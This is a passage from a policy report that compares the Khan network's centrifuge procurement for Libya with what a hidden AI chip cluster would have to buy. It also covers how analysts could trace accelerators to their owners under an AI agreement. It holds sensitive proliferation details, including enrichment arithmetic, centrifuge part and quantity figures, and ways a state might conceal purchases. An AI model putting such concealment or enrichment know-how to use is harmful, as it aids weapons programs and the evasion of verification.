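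The ban did little to stop the program, because Pakistan already had what it needed to replace the missing inverters. Nonpro Archive's *Pages 125-129 from FCO 372113* (2023), which summarizes a paper in the Foreign Office's files, lists similar inverters from an earlier contract, engineers trained to repair them, and full design information. An ordinary electronics manufacturer could copy the inverters, and conventional rotating generators could produce the same current. The paper also describes the jobs and profits Emerson would lose if the order were canceled, so it may overstate the case against a ban. But according to another Nonpro Archive summary, the Foreign Office, which was looking for ways to stop the order, also accepted that Pakistan had the technology and that delay might be the best result available.

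Britain and the United States then asked other supplier countries to refuse Pakistan's orders. The National Security Archive's *Early Phase of Campaign Brought U.S.-Pakistani Relations to Their "Lowest Ebb"* (2011) reproduces much of the correspondence. The United States had made about 300 such requests by August 1981. An American arms control official judged them fairly successful against the enrichment program. They had stopped a Swiss sale of centrifuge rotors and a French sale of bellows, although 1,000 of the bellows got through first. West Germany, whose diplomats thought their export controls were more than adequate, stopped selling inverters only after repeated requests.

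The requests were meant to delay Pakistan by forcing it to make parts it would rather have bought. The United States cut off aid in April 1979 after learning about the enrichment plant at Kahuta, but after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December it needed Pakistan's help and imposed no meaningful sanctions. By the mid-1980s Pakistan had enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon. British experts had correctly identified the purpose of the purchases years earlier, but Britain had no law to stop the first sale, and Pakistan could manage without the second by the time such a law existed.

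### The Libyan order

Khan first made Libya an offer in January 1984, but Libya declined because it lacked the people and industry to use the technology. It later returned to him and in 1997 received 20 assembled P1 centrifuges and parts for 200 more. In September 2000 it received two samples of the faster P2. It then ordered 5,000 P2s and later raised the order to 10,000, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008). The order included piping, vacuum equipment and motor drives.

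A P2 has roughly 100 different components, so 10,000 machines required about a million parts. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that the finished plant could have made enough highly enriched uranium for about ten weapons a year, and that Libya might have assembled it in four or five years. Other analysts doubt that Libya could have run it. *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), a commentary from the British defense institute RUSI, notes that much of the equipment barely left its packing crates.

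The network divided the work so that few of its suppliers saw more than a small part of a centrifuge. Malaysian police, the IAEA and Albright's institute later reconstructed much of the arrangement.

| Workshop | Work for Libya |
|---|---|
| SCOPE, Malaysia | Fixed aluminum parts for the P2, including outer casings |
| Another company near SCOPE | Aluminum rotor tubes for the P1 |
| Kirag, Switzerland | Housings for P2 motors |
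| Workshops in Turkey | Motors, power supplies and ring magnets |
| Tradefin, South Africa | Equipment to feed in and withdraw uranium hexafluoride, and a failed attempt to make P2 rotors |
| Workshop 1001, Libya | A planned machine shop for replacement and additional centrifuges |

The network never delivered the P2's rotating parts, including the maraging steel rotor, which is the hardest part to make and the easiest to recognize. Most of what moved through the workshops was therefore less suspicious than a complete set of centrifuge parts would have been.

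B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, organized much of the work. He had met Khan after winning a contract in the 1980s to sell air conditioners to Khan's laboratory. In 2001 he brought an order to Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a new subsidiary of a Malaysian oil services group. SCOPE had a staff of about 30. Tahir also sent it a technical consultant, Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer whose father had done business with Khan since the 1980s. Tinner equipped the factory with ordinary machine tools from Britain, France and Taiwan.

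Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) valued the order at 13 million ringgit, then about $3.4 million. (Laufer gives $13 million, probably from confusing the two currencies.) SCOPE made 14 types of part and sent them to a trading company in Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003.

### Aluminum from Singapore

SCOPE bought its metal from Bikar Metal Asia, the Singapore subsidiary of a German supplier. According to the Malaysian police, it bought 300 metric tons of two common aluminum alloys, grades 6061 and 6082, as tubes and bars. Neither alloy is strong enough to reach the limit on the dual-use list, and the police concluded that the materials were not controlled.

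The supplier's own papers contradict them. The Institute for Science and International Security, Albright's research group in Washington, obtained hundreds of Bikar documents in 2004 and later published some of them. One, described in the institute's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010), is a June 2002 invoice to Tinner that includes 7075 aluminum tubes, which are on the dual-use list, for P1 rotors. Iraq's rocket tubes were made of the same alloy, so an analyst who had learned from that mistake to dismiss orders for 7075 tubes would have been wrong about these.

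A delivery note for the casings lists one of the aluminum tubes with an outside diameter of 212 millimeters, an inside diameter of 168 and a length of 2,300. SCOPE cut each tube into two casings. A tube of that size weighs about 80 kilograms, so the 2,208 casings that Italian authorities later seized would have required about 90 tons of aluminum. To check in this way whether any casings were missing, an investigator would have needed both the supplier's invoices and the factory's output records.

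According to another note, SCOPE's predecessor bought aluminum in Singapore in November 2001 and had it sent to Kirag in Switzerland, which made it into motor housings. The housings then went to Turkey, where another workshop fitted the motors. No country along the way handled a complete centrifuge, and each country's customs records would have covered only part of the route.

The buyers made little effort to hide their dealings with Bikar. They wrote by fax, and in early 2002 SCOPE sent Bikar drawings of defective tubes, which Bikar used to ask its own supplier for a discount on about a fifth of the deliveries. The correspondence was revealing to anyone who knew what the tubes were for, but investigators obtained it only after the network had collapsed. It helped them reconstruct the supply chain but played no known part in its discovery.

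### What SCOPE said it was making

SCOPE's managers told the police that they thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry in Dubai. Their parent company worked in that industry, so the order seemed natural. The police accepted the explanation and added that the parts resembled ones used in petrochemical plants and water treatment. When the police showed photographs of the seized parts to Malaysia's nuclear licensing board, its experts replied that such parts could belong to many machines, and that they could not identify which one without seeing much more of the assembly.

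Albright and Hinderstein treat finished centrifuge components as goods made directly for nuclear use, even if the workshops that made them did not know it. The trigger list does too, naming casings and molecular pumps designed for centrifuges, both of which SCOPE made. A molecular pump in a centrifuge is a grooved sleeve that helps keep gas out of the space around the rotor. A general machine shop might not recognize one, but a centrifuge engineer with the drawing probably would.

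The quantities were another clue. The police list of seized items includes 2,208 casings, 2,208 molecular pumps and 2,208 crash rings. Because the numbers match exactly, the parts probably belong to the same machine, one of each. They would be enough for 2,208 centrifuges, more than a fifth of Libya's order, although Laufer puts the cargo at parts for only 1,000 and the numbers of other parts vary. SCOPE's managers could see the matching numbers but had no particular reason to think of a centrifuge.

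Tinner's behavior was more unusual than the parts themselves. He took back his drawings as soon as the workers had finished a component, and erased the copies on the factory's computer. He said he was protecting trade secrets, and the staff believed him. Manufacturers do guard their designs, so these precautions were weak evidence of wrongdoing. When he left in October 2003, he took the computer's hard disk and his own personnel file. Protecting trade secrets didn't explain why he took the personnel file, but the last shipment had already left by then.

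The police had an interest in clearing a Malaysian company, and they spent much of their report arguing that neither SCOPE nor Malaysia broke any rules. Their account of the managers' ignorance is still plausible, because Albright and Hinderstein, who had no such interest, also write that the owners seemed unaware. They add that companies like SCOPE had little reason to check a cover story, because their governments were unlikely to punish them for believing it.

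### How intelligence agencies found the shipment

SCOPE's delivery papers covered the shipments only as far as Dubai, much as the records of a smuggled AI server can end with a reseller. The police found no document in the factory that mentioned Libya. In Dubai's free-trade zone, where officials made few meaningful checks, the network could repack goods and send them on under new papers. OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation* excerpts a press report in which American officials said the last SCOPE shipment left Dubai as "used machinery". The wooden boxes inside the containers still had SCOPE's logo on them.

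The same officials said that the CIA had penetrated the factory and knew when workers loaded the five containers in August 2003. Satellites followed the shipment to Dubai, where the network transferred it to the *BBC China*, a German-owned cargo ship. After the ship passed through the Suez Canal on its way to Libya, the US government ordered the seizure. The *BBC China* made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in southern Italy on 4 October. According to one account cited by RUSI, American and Italian authorities gave the captain the numbers of the containers they wanted, and American military trucks took them to a guarded warehouse.

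The investigators knew which five containers to remove because they had followed them from a factory they already suspected. Trade statistics would not have led anyone to those containers, because the cargo would have looked ordinary. Malaysia's export data could at most have shown aluminum parts going to a trading company in Dubai, and the onward papers described used machinery.

The Americans and their allies did not intercept centrifuge parts from Turkey that were also aboard the *BBC China*, which supports this explanation. A search based on the ship's cargo papers, or on shipments to Libya in general, might have found both consignments, while informants in Malaysia would more likely have led only to the Malaysian one.

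The public evidence about the informants comes mainly from officials and from people who interviewed them. RUSI states that Western intelligence had moles in the network by 2003, while Albright and Hinderstein say it had partly penetrated the network in 2000. Accounts differ on when Tinner began to help the CIA. Some give 2000 or 2001, while Swiss prosecutors date his formal relationship with the agency to 2003. ISIS considers the earlier dates doubtful because Tinner was still trying to get good tubes for the centrifuges in March 2002, although an informant might have done the same to keep the network's trust.

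The seizure gave Britain and the United States physical proof they could show others without exposing their informants. They used it in secret talks with Libya, which renounced its weapons program on 19 December 2003. Libya then gave inspectors its equipment and records, which revealed far more about the network than the five containers had.

Even with informants, the agencies knew little about the money. George Tenet, then head of the CIA, later wrote that his agency believed Khan had charged Libya $100 million. When the Americans mentioned the figure, the Libyans said they had thought the price was $200 million.

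### What the agencies missed

In March 2004, five months after the search at Taranto, another container of P2 parts from the *BBC China* arrived in Libya. According to Laufer, Libya reported it to American intelligence and the IAEA and warned that more goods might follow. Tahir told the Malaysian police that he had sent electrical cabinets and voltage regulators to Libya two weeks after the seizure, and that they had arrived without difficulty. If Libya had not decided to cooperate, it could have kept these goods.

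A consignment of equipment for handling uranium hexafluoride never reached Libya, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2004). IAEA inspectors were still looking for it in August 2004. Albright and Hinderstein warned in 2005 that investigators might not have found every workshop and some parts could have gone to unidentified customers.

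The greater failure was missing the sales of the previous fifteen years. In the mid-1980s Khan reportedly began ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed. Western intelligence services knew about his purchases but believed they were all for Pakistan. To notice the surplus, they would have needed to know how many centrifuges Pakistan was building and how many parts it was wasting. Analysts may also stop asking where goods go once they have an explanation for the purchases.

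Iran received centrifuge drawings in the late 1980s and components over the following years. Tahir told the police about a later delivery, in 1994 or 1995, of two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan. He sent them through Dubai on an Iranian company's ship. An Iranian paid about $3 million in cash, delivered in two briefcases. The sale produced no new order to a manufacturer and, if Tahir's account is right, no bank transfer, so a search of purchase records would have had little chance of finding it. By the early 1990s, Western agencies suspected that Pakistan was helping Iran, but their governments did little about it.

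North Korea is believed to have received about two dozen centrifuges around 2000, though the dates and full contents of the deliveries are uncertain. Khan traveled there with military staff. Their programs were exempt from Pakistan's normal export controls, so the trade may have left no export licenses to examine. In early 2003 the United States announced sanctions on his laboratory for missile deals, but it considered its evidence of nuclear transfers insufficient.

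Goods that North Korea bought from private companies were easier to detect. In April 2003 German authorities had a ship stopped at the Suez Canal with a large cargo of strong aluminum tubing for North Korea. The tubes' dimensions suggested that they were for P2 centrifuge casings. This evidence existed because the buyer had ordered new tubes of a particular size from an outside supplier. Iran didn't need to do that when it bought Pakistan's old machines.

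### Refused orders and the IAEA

The IAEA began its own investigation with the equipment in Libya and worked back to the suppliers. The United States removed the centrifuge parts in January 2004, and the agency analyzed an inventory of them. It compared shipping and payment documents with Libya's statements and interviewed members of the network. By 2008 it had linked the manufacture and shipping to 13 countries, including Japan, South Korea and Spain.

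The agency traced the route of Libya's uranium hexafluoride but could not confirm where it came from. It learned only in 2007, from members of the network, that Libya's dealings with Khan had begun before 1995. Libya had left these contacts out of its original account and had lost many of the documents.

Albright and Hinderstein blame part of the IAEA's earlier ignorance on gaps in what governments reported to it. Smugglers describe goods made for nuclear use as something else, so the exporting government does not know it has anything to report under the Additional Protocol. Dual-use items are more likely to be exported under a license, even if the buyer has lied about their purpose, so reports on these exports would give the agency more to examine. In 2005, members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not tell one another when they granted a license, and the IAEA was not routinely told even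 about refusals.

The IAEA set up a small unit to analyze nuclear trade in 2004, after the discoveries in Libya. It also began asking governments to put it in touch with manufacturers willing to share suspicious enquiries. Companies take part voluntarily, and they can tell the agency about buyers they turned away, who don't appear in customs data because no goods crossed a border. The only record of such an enquiry may be a message in the manufacturer's files, which can contain the specification, the quantity, the buyer's address and the stated use.

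Analysts can compare the specification with known centrifuge designs and search older cases for the same address. They can also check whether the state has declared a facility that would need the goods. If not, they can ask the state to explain or have inspectors raise the matter on their next visit. The buyer probably still needs the item, so other manufacturers may have received the same request.

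Pakistan's second inverter enquiry would have suited such a system, because firms in three countries appear to have been competing for the order and each could have reported it. Buyers often ask several firms for a price, so three matching enquiries would not have proved a secret program. But the agency would have known which governments to warn, and by comparing the enquiries with the 1976 order, it would have seen that Pakistan wanted more of the same equipment.

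The SCOPE order would have been harder to catch this way. A company reports an enquiry only if it finds the enquiry suspicious, and SCOPE apparently saw nothing suspicious. Bikar was selling mostly common alloys to a machine shop with a believable use for them. Bikar's best reason to file a report was the 7075 tubing, which needed a license.

The IAEA has published little about what companies have told it or how its analysts used the information. Companies want to protect their customers' confidence, and buyers could learn from a public account what to avoid. No publicly known case shows that a supplier's report first led the agency to a secret enrichment plant. The reports may still have helped inspectors test what states declared, but outsiders cannot tell how often.

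## What a centrifuge plant and a hidden cluster each have to buy

A plant that makes enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb a year needs about 5,000 P1 centrifuges or 1,000 P2s. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s needs 12,500 servers, costs more than a hundred times as much as the P2s and draws more than a thousand times as much power. But the cluster would have accounted for less than 1 per cent of the AI computing power that chip companies sold in 2025, whereas centrifuges have hardly any lawful buyers.

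Both sizes are assumptions. A centrifuge plant that can supply one bomb a year is small, about a tenth of what Libya ordered. A site with 100,000 H100s would have matched the largest AI data center that Epoch AI knew of in September 2024.

### The centrifuge list

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which take account of both how much uranium a plant handles and how far it separates the isotopes. The calculation gives each kilogram of uranium a value that depends on x, its share of uranium-235:

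V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

The work equals the value of the product plus the value of the waste, minus the value of the feed, with each value multiplied by the mass of that material.

Suppose the plant starts with natural uranium (0.711 per cent uranium-235), makes a product of 90 per cent and leaves 0.3 per cent in the waste. All the uranium-235 in the feed has to end up in either the product or the waste. Each kilogram of product therefore takes (90 − 0.3) / (0.711 − 0.3), or about 218 kilograms of feed, and leaves 217 kilograms of waste. The formula gives values of 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 4.869 for the feed, so the work per kilogram of product is:

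(1 × 1.758) + (217.2 × 5.771) − (218.2 × 4.869) ≈ 193 SWU

Making 25 kilograms of 90 per cent enriched uranium takes about 4,800 separative work units (SWU) and 5.5 tons of natural uranium. The IAEA's benchmark is slightly higher because it counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 alone, which requires 27.8 kilograms of 90 per cent material and about 5,400 SWU. A round figure of 5,000 SWU is close enough for both.

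The number of machines depends on how much work each one does. At roughly 1 SWU a year for a P1 and 5 for a P2, the plant would need 5,000 P1s or 1,000 P2s. The P2 figure agrees with Albright and Hinderstein's estimate that Libya's 10,000 machines could have supplied about ten weapons a year. The P1 figure can be checked more loosely against Iran's 2015 nuclear agreement, which let Iran enrich with 5,060 machines derived from the P1. American officials thought Iran would then need about a year to make material for one bomb, but their estimate also allowed for a small stock of partly enriched uranium and the time needed to rearrange the machines.

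The rotors contain little metal. An aluminum tube 100 millimeters wide and 1.8 meters long, with a 1-millimeter wall, weighs about 1.6 kilograms, so 5,000 of them weigh 8 tons. If a steel P2 rotor weighs about 2 kilograms, 1,000 need 2 tons of maraging steel. The builder would have to buy extra to cover machining waste and rejected parts. The casings are much heavier. SCOPE, the Malaysian workshop, used about 40 kilograms of aluminum for each P2 casing, or 40 tons for 1,000 machines. Most of the weight in a P2 order is therefore ordinary aluminum alloy, and maraging steel, the most revealing material, is a small part of it.

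If each inverter drives 100 centrifuges, the plant needs 50 inverters for P1s or 10 for P2s, plus spares. Modern commercial plants use about 50 kilowatt-hours of electricity per SWU, but older designs are less efficient, so 200 is a cautious allowance. At that rate, producing 5,000 SWU a year takes 1 million kilowatt-hours, which is a steady load of about 114 kilowatts. This is roughly what 100 H100s draw, and Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that a data center of that size fits inside a 12-meter shipping container.

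Libya's deal with the Khan network gives a rough idea of the cost. The black-market price was $100 million to $200 million for a package that included 10,000 P2 centrifuges, piping and motor drives. That is $10,000 to $20,000 per centrifuge, so 1,000 would cost $10 million to $20 million.

### The cluster list

An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates it by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by those of an H100. The unit can be used to add up the capacity of different chips, though their actual performance can differ from this rating.

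Data centers usually install H100s in servers of eight, so 100,000 chips fill 12,500 servers. Each chip has five stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), for a total of 500,000 stacks holding 8 million gigabytes. At the $10 to $20 per gigabyte given in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the memory costs $80 million to $160 million. A state would order HBM separately only if it made its own accelerators, because finished servers already include it.

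Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 12,500 of them would draw up to 127.5 megawatts. According to Epoch AI, cooling and other infrastructure add 20 to 50 per cent, which brings the whole facility to between 153 and 191 megawatts, or about 165 if the overhead is 30 per cent. Epoch's chip sales page uses a cruder rule, that a data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its accelerators. The accelerators account for 5.6 kilowatts per server, or 70 megawatts in total, so this rule gives 140 megawatts.

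Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100s would scale up to only 100 megawatts for 100,000. The gap is smaller than it looks because servers rarely all run at their maximum. Epoch puts average consumption at 60 to 80 per cent of capacity, or about 100 to 130 megawatts for this cluster. An analyst should use peak capacity to estimate transformer size and average consumption to estimate the electricity bill.

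Engineers rate large chillers in tons of refrigeration, each equal to 3.517 kilowatts of heat removal. Removing 130,000 kilowatts of heat would take about 37,000 tons, or 25 chillers of 1,500 tons each, plus spares.

Transformers are rated in megavolt-amperes (MVA). A load needs slightly more MVA than megawatts, because part of the current does no useful work. If 95 per cent of the capacity is useful, a 165-megawatt load needs about 174 MVA. An operator who wants to keep running when a transformer fails might buy three 100 MVA units, since two can carry the load. Inside the site, at least 70 smaller transformers of 2.5 MVA each would lower the voltage again.

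Each H100 normally has one network connection of 400 gigabits per second. If the switches have 128 ports of that speed and form three layers, with enough capacity for every H100 to send data at full speed at once, a cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 3,900 switches. Each switch in the bottom layer uses 64 ports for H100s and 64 for the middle layer, so the bottom layer needs 100,000 / 64, or 1,563 switches. The middle layer needs the same number. The top layer needs half as many, because its switches use all 128 ports to connect to the middle layer.

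The accelerators connect to the bottom layer through 100,000 links, and each layer connects to the next through another 100,000, for a total of 300,000. Copper cable can handle the shortest links, so the cluster needs between 200,000 and 300,000 optical ones. A builder could save money by putting fewer links in the upper layers, but distant chips would then exchange data more slowly.

Epoch's reported prices for H100 servers work out to about $24,000 to $35,000 per accelerator, so the servers for a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would cost $2.4 billion to $3.5 billion. Networking made up 18 per cent of Nvidia's data center revenue in one recent quarter. If the cluster's budget were split the same way, the network would add $0.5 billion to $0.8 billion. The building, transformers and chillers would cost extra.

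### The same cluster with newer chips

A state could buy the same computing power in far fewer pieces. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 is a rack of 72 B300 accelerators, which Nvidia began shipping in mid-2025. In Epoch AI's sales data, each B300 counts as about 2.53 H100-equivalents, so the cluster would need about 39,600 accelerators, or 550 racks.

At about 140 kilowatts per rack, the equipment draws 77 megawatts and the whole facility about 100. The cooling requirement falls to about 22,000 tons. Epoch cites prices of $3 million to $4 million per rack, or $1.7 billion to $2.2 billion for the cluster. The power figures are plausible for a working fleet. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents on 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI had a mixture of older and newer chips, and its average of 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent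 falls between the 1.0 for the GB300 facility and the 1.65 for the H100 one.

With eight HBM stacks on each B300, the newer cluster needs about 317,000 stacks, down from 500,000. But its total memory is over 40 per cent higher, at 11.4 million gigabytes instead of 8 million, because each chip has 288 gigabytes instead of 80. An analyst who compares only the number of stacks would wrongly conclude that the newer cluster needs less memory.

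The network shrinks less than the number of accelerators does, because each B300 has an 800-gigabit connection. The switches from the earlier example can handle 64 links at that speed, and the same three-layer design needs about 3,100 switches and 119,000 links. Copper cables connect the 72 accelerators in each rack to one another and need no optical parts.

For 10,000 H100-equivalents, nearly every figure falls by a factor of ten. A cluster of H100s would need 1,250 servers and about 17 megawatts. A cluster of GB300s would need 55 racks and 10 megawatts.

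| | 5,000 P1s | 1,000 P2s | 100,000 H100s | 550 GB300 racks | 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 5,000 SWU a year | 5,000 SWU a year | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 H100-equivalents |
| Main units | 5,000 centrifuges | 1,000 centrifuges | 12,500 servers | 550 racks | 1,250 servers |
| Key material or part | 8 tons of aluminum in rotors | 2 tons of maraging steel in rotors | 500,000 HBM stacks | 317,000 HBM stacks | 50,000 HBM stacks |
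| Drives or switches | 50 inverters | 10 inverters | 3,900 switches | 3,100 switches | 390 switches |
| Network links | none of note | none of note | 300,000 | 119,000 | 30,000 |
| Facility power | 0.1 MW | 0.1 MW | 165 MW | 100 MW | 17 MW |
| Cooling | about 30 tons | about 30 tons | 37,000 tons | 22,000 tons | 3,700 tons |
| Transformer capacity, without spares | 0.1 MVA | 0.1 MVA | 174 MVA | 105 MVA | 17 MVA |
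| Cost of main units | no price available | $10–20 million | $2.4–3.5 billion | $1.7–2.2 billion | $240–350 million |
| Share of lawful sales | hardly any comparable orders | hardly any comparable orders | 0.75% of 2025 | 0.75% of 2025 | 0.08% of 2025 |

### Each order against its market

Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). (Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 20.2 million chips comes from the same data, which count H100-equivalents, not individual chips.) Epoch also estimates that the total tripled during 2025, so roughly 13 million were sold that year. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents is 0.5 per cent of the total and 0.75 per cent of the year's sales, or less than three days' worth. A cluster of 10,000 is about seven hours' worth. Most of Epoch's estimates could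 be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, but the larger cluster would still be about 1 per cent of annual sales or less.

Lawful companies place orders of this size. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) lists an announced order by the data center company IREN for 50,000 B300s, or about 126,000 H100-equivalents. By the end of May 2026, Epoch's incomplete list of large data centers included about 20 sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents. The power demand wouldn't stand out worldwide either. Arnold's *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (2026) reports that data centers with more than 23 gigawatts of computing equipment were under construction in September 2025. The cluster's 130 megawatts of servers would be about 0.6 per cent of that.

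A secret enrichment plant's purchases stand out more than a secret cluster's, even though the plant is a much smaller share of world capacity. One bomb's worth of enrichment takes 5,000 SWU, less than 0.01 per cent of the roughly 60 million SWU that commercial plants can perform in a year. The purchases stand out because only a few organizations enrich uranium on a commercial scale, and they make their own centrifuges or get them from closely related companies, so almost none of their demand reaches an independent supplier. There are no public statistics on lawful exports of finished rotors, but an order for 1,000 from an unfamiliar trading company would probably exceed all the other orders of its kind that year.

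This advantage applies mainly to finished parts. Two tons of maraging steel would be a modest order for an aerospace company, and the 300 tons of aluminum that SCOPE bought aroused no suspicion. If the centrifuge builder can shape its own rotors, an analyst may have only the metal and machine tool purchases as evidence, which makes the difference between the two projects much smaller.

For a hidden cluster, even an order for the finished parts is weak evidence. A secret program certainly needs accelerators, but so do all the lawful buyers, so the order has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The analyst has to look instead at who the buyer is, or at whether the chips ever reached a declared data center.

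### Smaller markets within the total

An order that is small compared with worldwide sales of AI chips can still be a large share of the sales of older models. Epoch estimates that Nvidia sold about 791,000 H100s and H200s (a version with more memory) in the third quarter of 2024. A year later the figure was only about 127,000, because customers had moved to newer models. An order for 100,000 new H100s in the third quarter of 2025 would have been nearly 80 per cent of that quarter's H100 and H200 sales. The same computing power in B300s would have been about 7 per cent of B300 sales in the same quarter. A state that wants to avoid attention therefore gains nothing by ordering an older model new, although it might find second-hand ones.

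How much an order stands out also depends on the buyer's country. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. That is about a million H100-equivalents, so the cluster would be a tenth of known Chinese holdings. In a country with no large data centers, the same order would exceed all other recorded purchases. An analyst should therefore compare an order with lawful demand in the country where the chips are going. This works only if the importer has declared the right country, because a buyer can hide a large order among the purchases of a neighboring country with many data centers.

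### How much depends on the size of the cluster

A cluster would need 1.3 million H100-equivalents to reach 10 per cent of 2025 sales. The largest site that Epoch had observed by the end of May 2026, Meta's Prometheus, had about 760,000. A secret cluster big enough to stand out in the world market would therefore have been larger than any known data center. With H100s, it would draw more than 2 gigawatts, and its power supply would be much harder to hide than its purchases.

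At the other extreme, one of the proposed AI agreements would monitor any cluster above 16 H100s. Two servers contain that many. Together they cost roughly $400,000 to $560,000 and need about 20 kilowatts before cooling. A university department could order them. A purchase this small would not stand out in market shares, so an inspector could find such a cluster only by following individual chips.

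The share also shrinks as the total grows. Since the total tripled in 2025, 100,000 H100-equivalents must have been about 1.5 per cent of it at the end of 2024. Epoch expects similar growth in 2026, which would bring the share below 0.2 per cent by the end of the year. Researchers also keep finding more efficient ways to train models, so a given task may need less computing power and a cluster that matters could be smaller.

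An AI agreement could reverse this trend. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include caps on chip production. If a cap reduced lawful sales to 1 million H100-equivalents a year, an order for 100,000 would be 10 per cent of the market. But a secret program could try to buy chips sold before the cap instead.

Splitting the cluster among several buildings reduces the size of each purchase but not the total. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that better distributed training methods could let several sites of about 5,000 chips each jointly carry out one large training run. Twenty such sites would hold 100,000 H100s, and the servers at each would draw only 6.4 megawatts. An analyst who looked at transformer orders one by one would see twenty medium-sized data centers, but a count of all the chips that entered the country would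 still reveal the shortfall.

Shrinking a centrifuge plant does less to hide its purchases. With half as many machines, the plant would take two years to produce the same material, and an order for 500 P2 rotors is almost as hard to explain as one for 1,000. Starting with reactor fuel would reduce the order further. Fuel enriched to about 4 per cent uranium-235 has already received about three-quarters of the work needed to reach 90 per cent. A state that diverted nearly 700 kilograms of it would need only about 1,250 SWU to produce the same 25 kilograms, or 250 P2s working for a year. But it would have to account for the missing fuel to inspectors, who might notice the loss before anyone noticed the rotor order.

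## Tracing accelerators from the factory to the user

A state that cannot make its own accelerators has to buy them, and there are few suppliers. Epoch AI tracks five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) that together supply the large majority of the world's AI computing power. Through 2025, Google and Amazon kept nearly all of their chips for their own data centers, so an importer had to buy from Nvidia, AMD or Huawei, or from one of their customers.

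Accelerators are also expensive enough to count one by one. Servers cost $24,000 to $35,000 per H100, and manufacturers put serial numbers on the equipment. An investigator who finds a server can ask the manufacturer which order it belonged to. Investigators can rarely do this with copper cable or a tube of common aluminum alloy.

Companies and laboratories use accelerators by the thousand in data centers to train and run AI, choose posts and advertisements for social networks, and run scientific simulations. Steelworks and hospitals don't need them in such numbers. An order for 100,000 accelerators therefore shows that someone is equipping a very large computing site or plans to resell the chips. It doesn't show that the site is secret, but it gives analysts a set of chips with serial numbers to trace.

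Accelerators become harder to trace at the first resale. Nvidia often sells them to a server assembler, which may sell the servers to a distributor or a cloud company. Nvidia records the revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, so its accounts may identify the assembler but not the operator.

### What "traced to an owner" means

Epoch divided estimated chip sales, measured in H100-equivalents, among buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten describe this as tracing 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, which sounds as if someone had followed each chip to its buyer.

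Three of Epoch AI's other figures add up to the 15.7 million. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or about 14.3 million H100-equivalents. Elon Musk's xAI had about 550,000, and CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, had about 852,000. A "traced" chip is therefore apparently one that Epoch assigns to one of these seven American companies.

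Most assignments of chips to companies are based on shares of revenue. Nvidia has said that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data center sales. Epoch AI divides that half among them using financial analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's spending on equipment. It attributes about 21 per cent of Nvidia's 2025 data center revenue to Microsoft and about 13 per cent to Meta.

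The estimate for CoreWeave is better because the company publishes more. CoreWeave reported 53,000 accelerators and 70 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 accelerators and 360 megawatts a year later. The 197,000 new accelerators came with 290 megawatts, or 1,472 watts each, including their share of the other equipment. Epoch adjusted this ratio for newer models and used it to estimate the number of accelerators from the company's 2025 power figures. It then calculated that such a fleet should have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, compared with CoreWeave's reported revenue of $5.1 billion.

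An inspector could test a state's declaration in the same way, by checking whether the chips, power and income are consistent. The test would expose a data center whose operator declared too few chips, but not a cluster missing from the declaration, because the cluster's power and costs would be missing too.

Of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI does not assign to the seven companies, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers and 3.36 million to "Other" owners. Epoch says the "Other" owners are probably dozens of smaller cloud companies, projects backed by governments outside the United States, businesses that run their own AI, and research laboratories. Nvidia chips smuggled into China probably also fall under "Other", because Nvidia's sales include them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted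 for. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

Epoch's corrections show how uncertain that bound is. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) reported that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from "Other", which inflated that category and the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents. This error was as large as the whole unexplained amount, or ten clusters of 100,000 H100s. A few weeks earlier, Epoch AI (2026) had cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed its volumes.

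The bound also assumes that every chip assigned to a large company is in a data center that the company would declare. If the United States wanted a secret cluster, it could most easily get the chips from one of the seven American companies, and those chips would be among the 15.7 million that Epoch has "traced". The figures are more useful for checking a state whose companies own few accelerators.

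Epoch's ownership data end with the fourth quarter of 2025, so they exclude everything sold in 2026. If the world total kept growing as fast as it did in 2025, it reached about 46 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026. If the unassigned share stayed the same, about 10 million of those would be unassigned.

### Comparing sales with known sites

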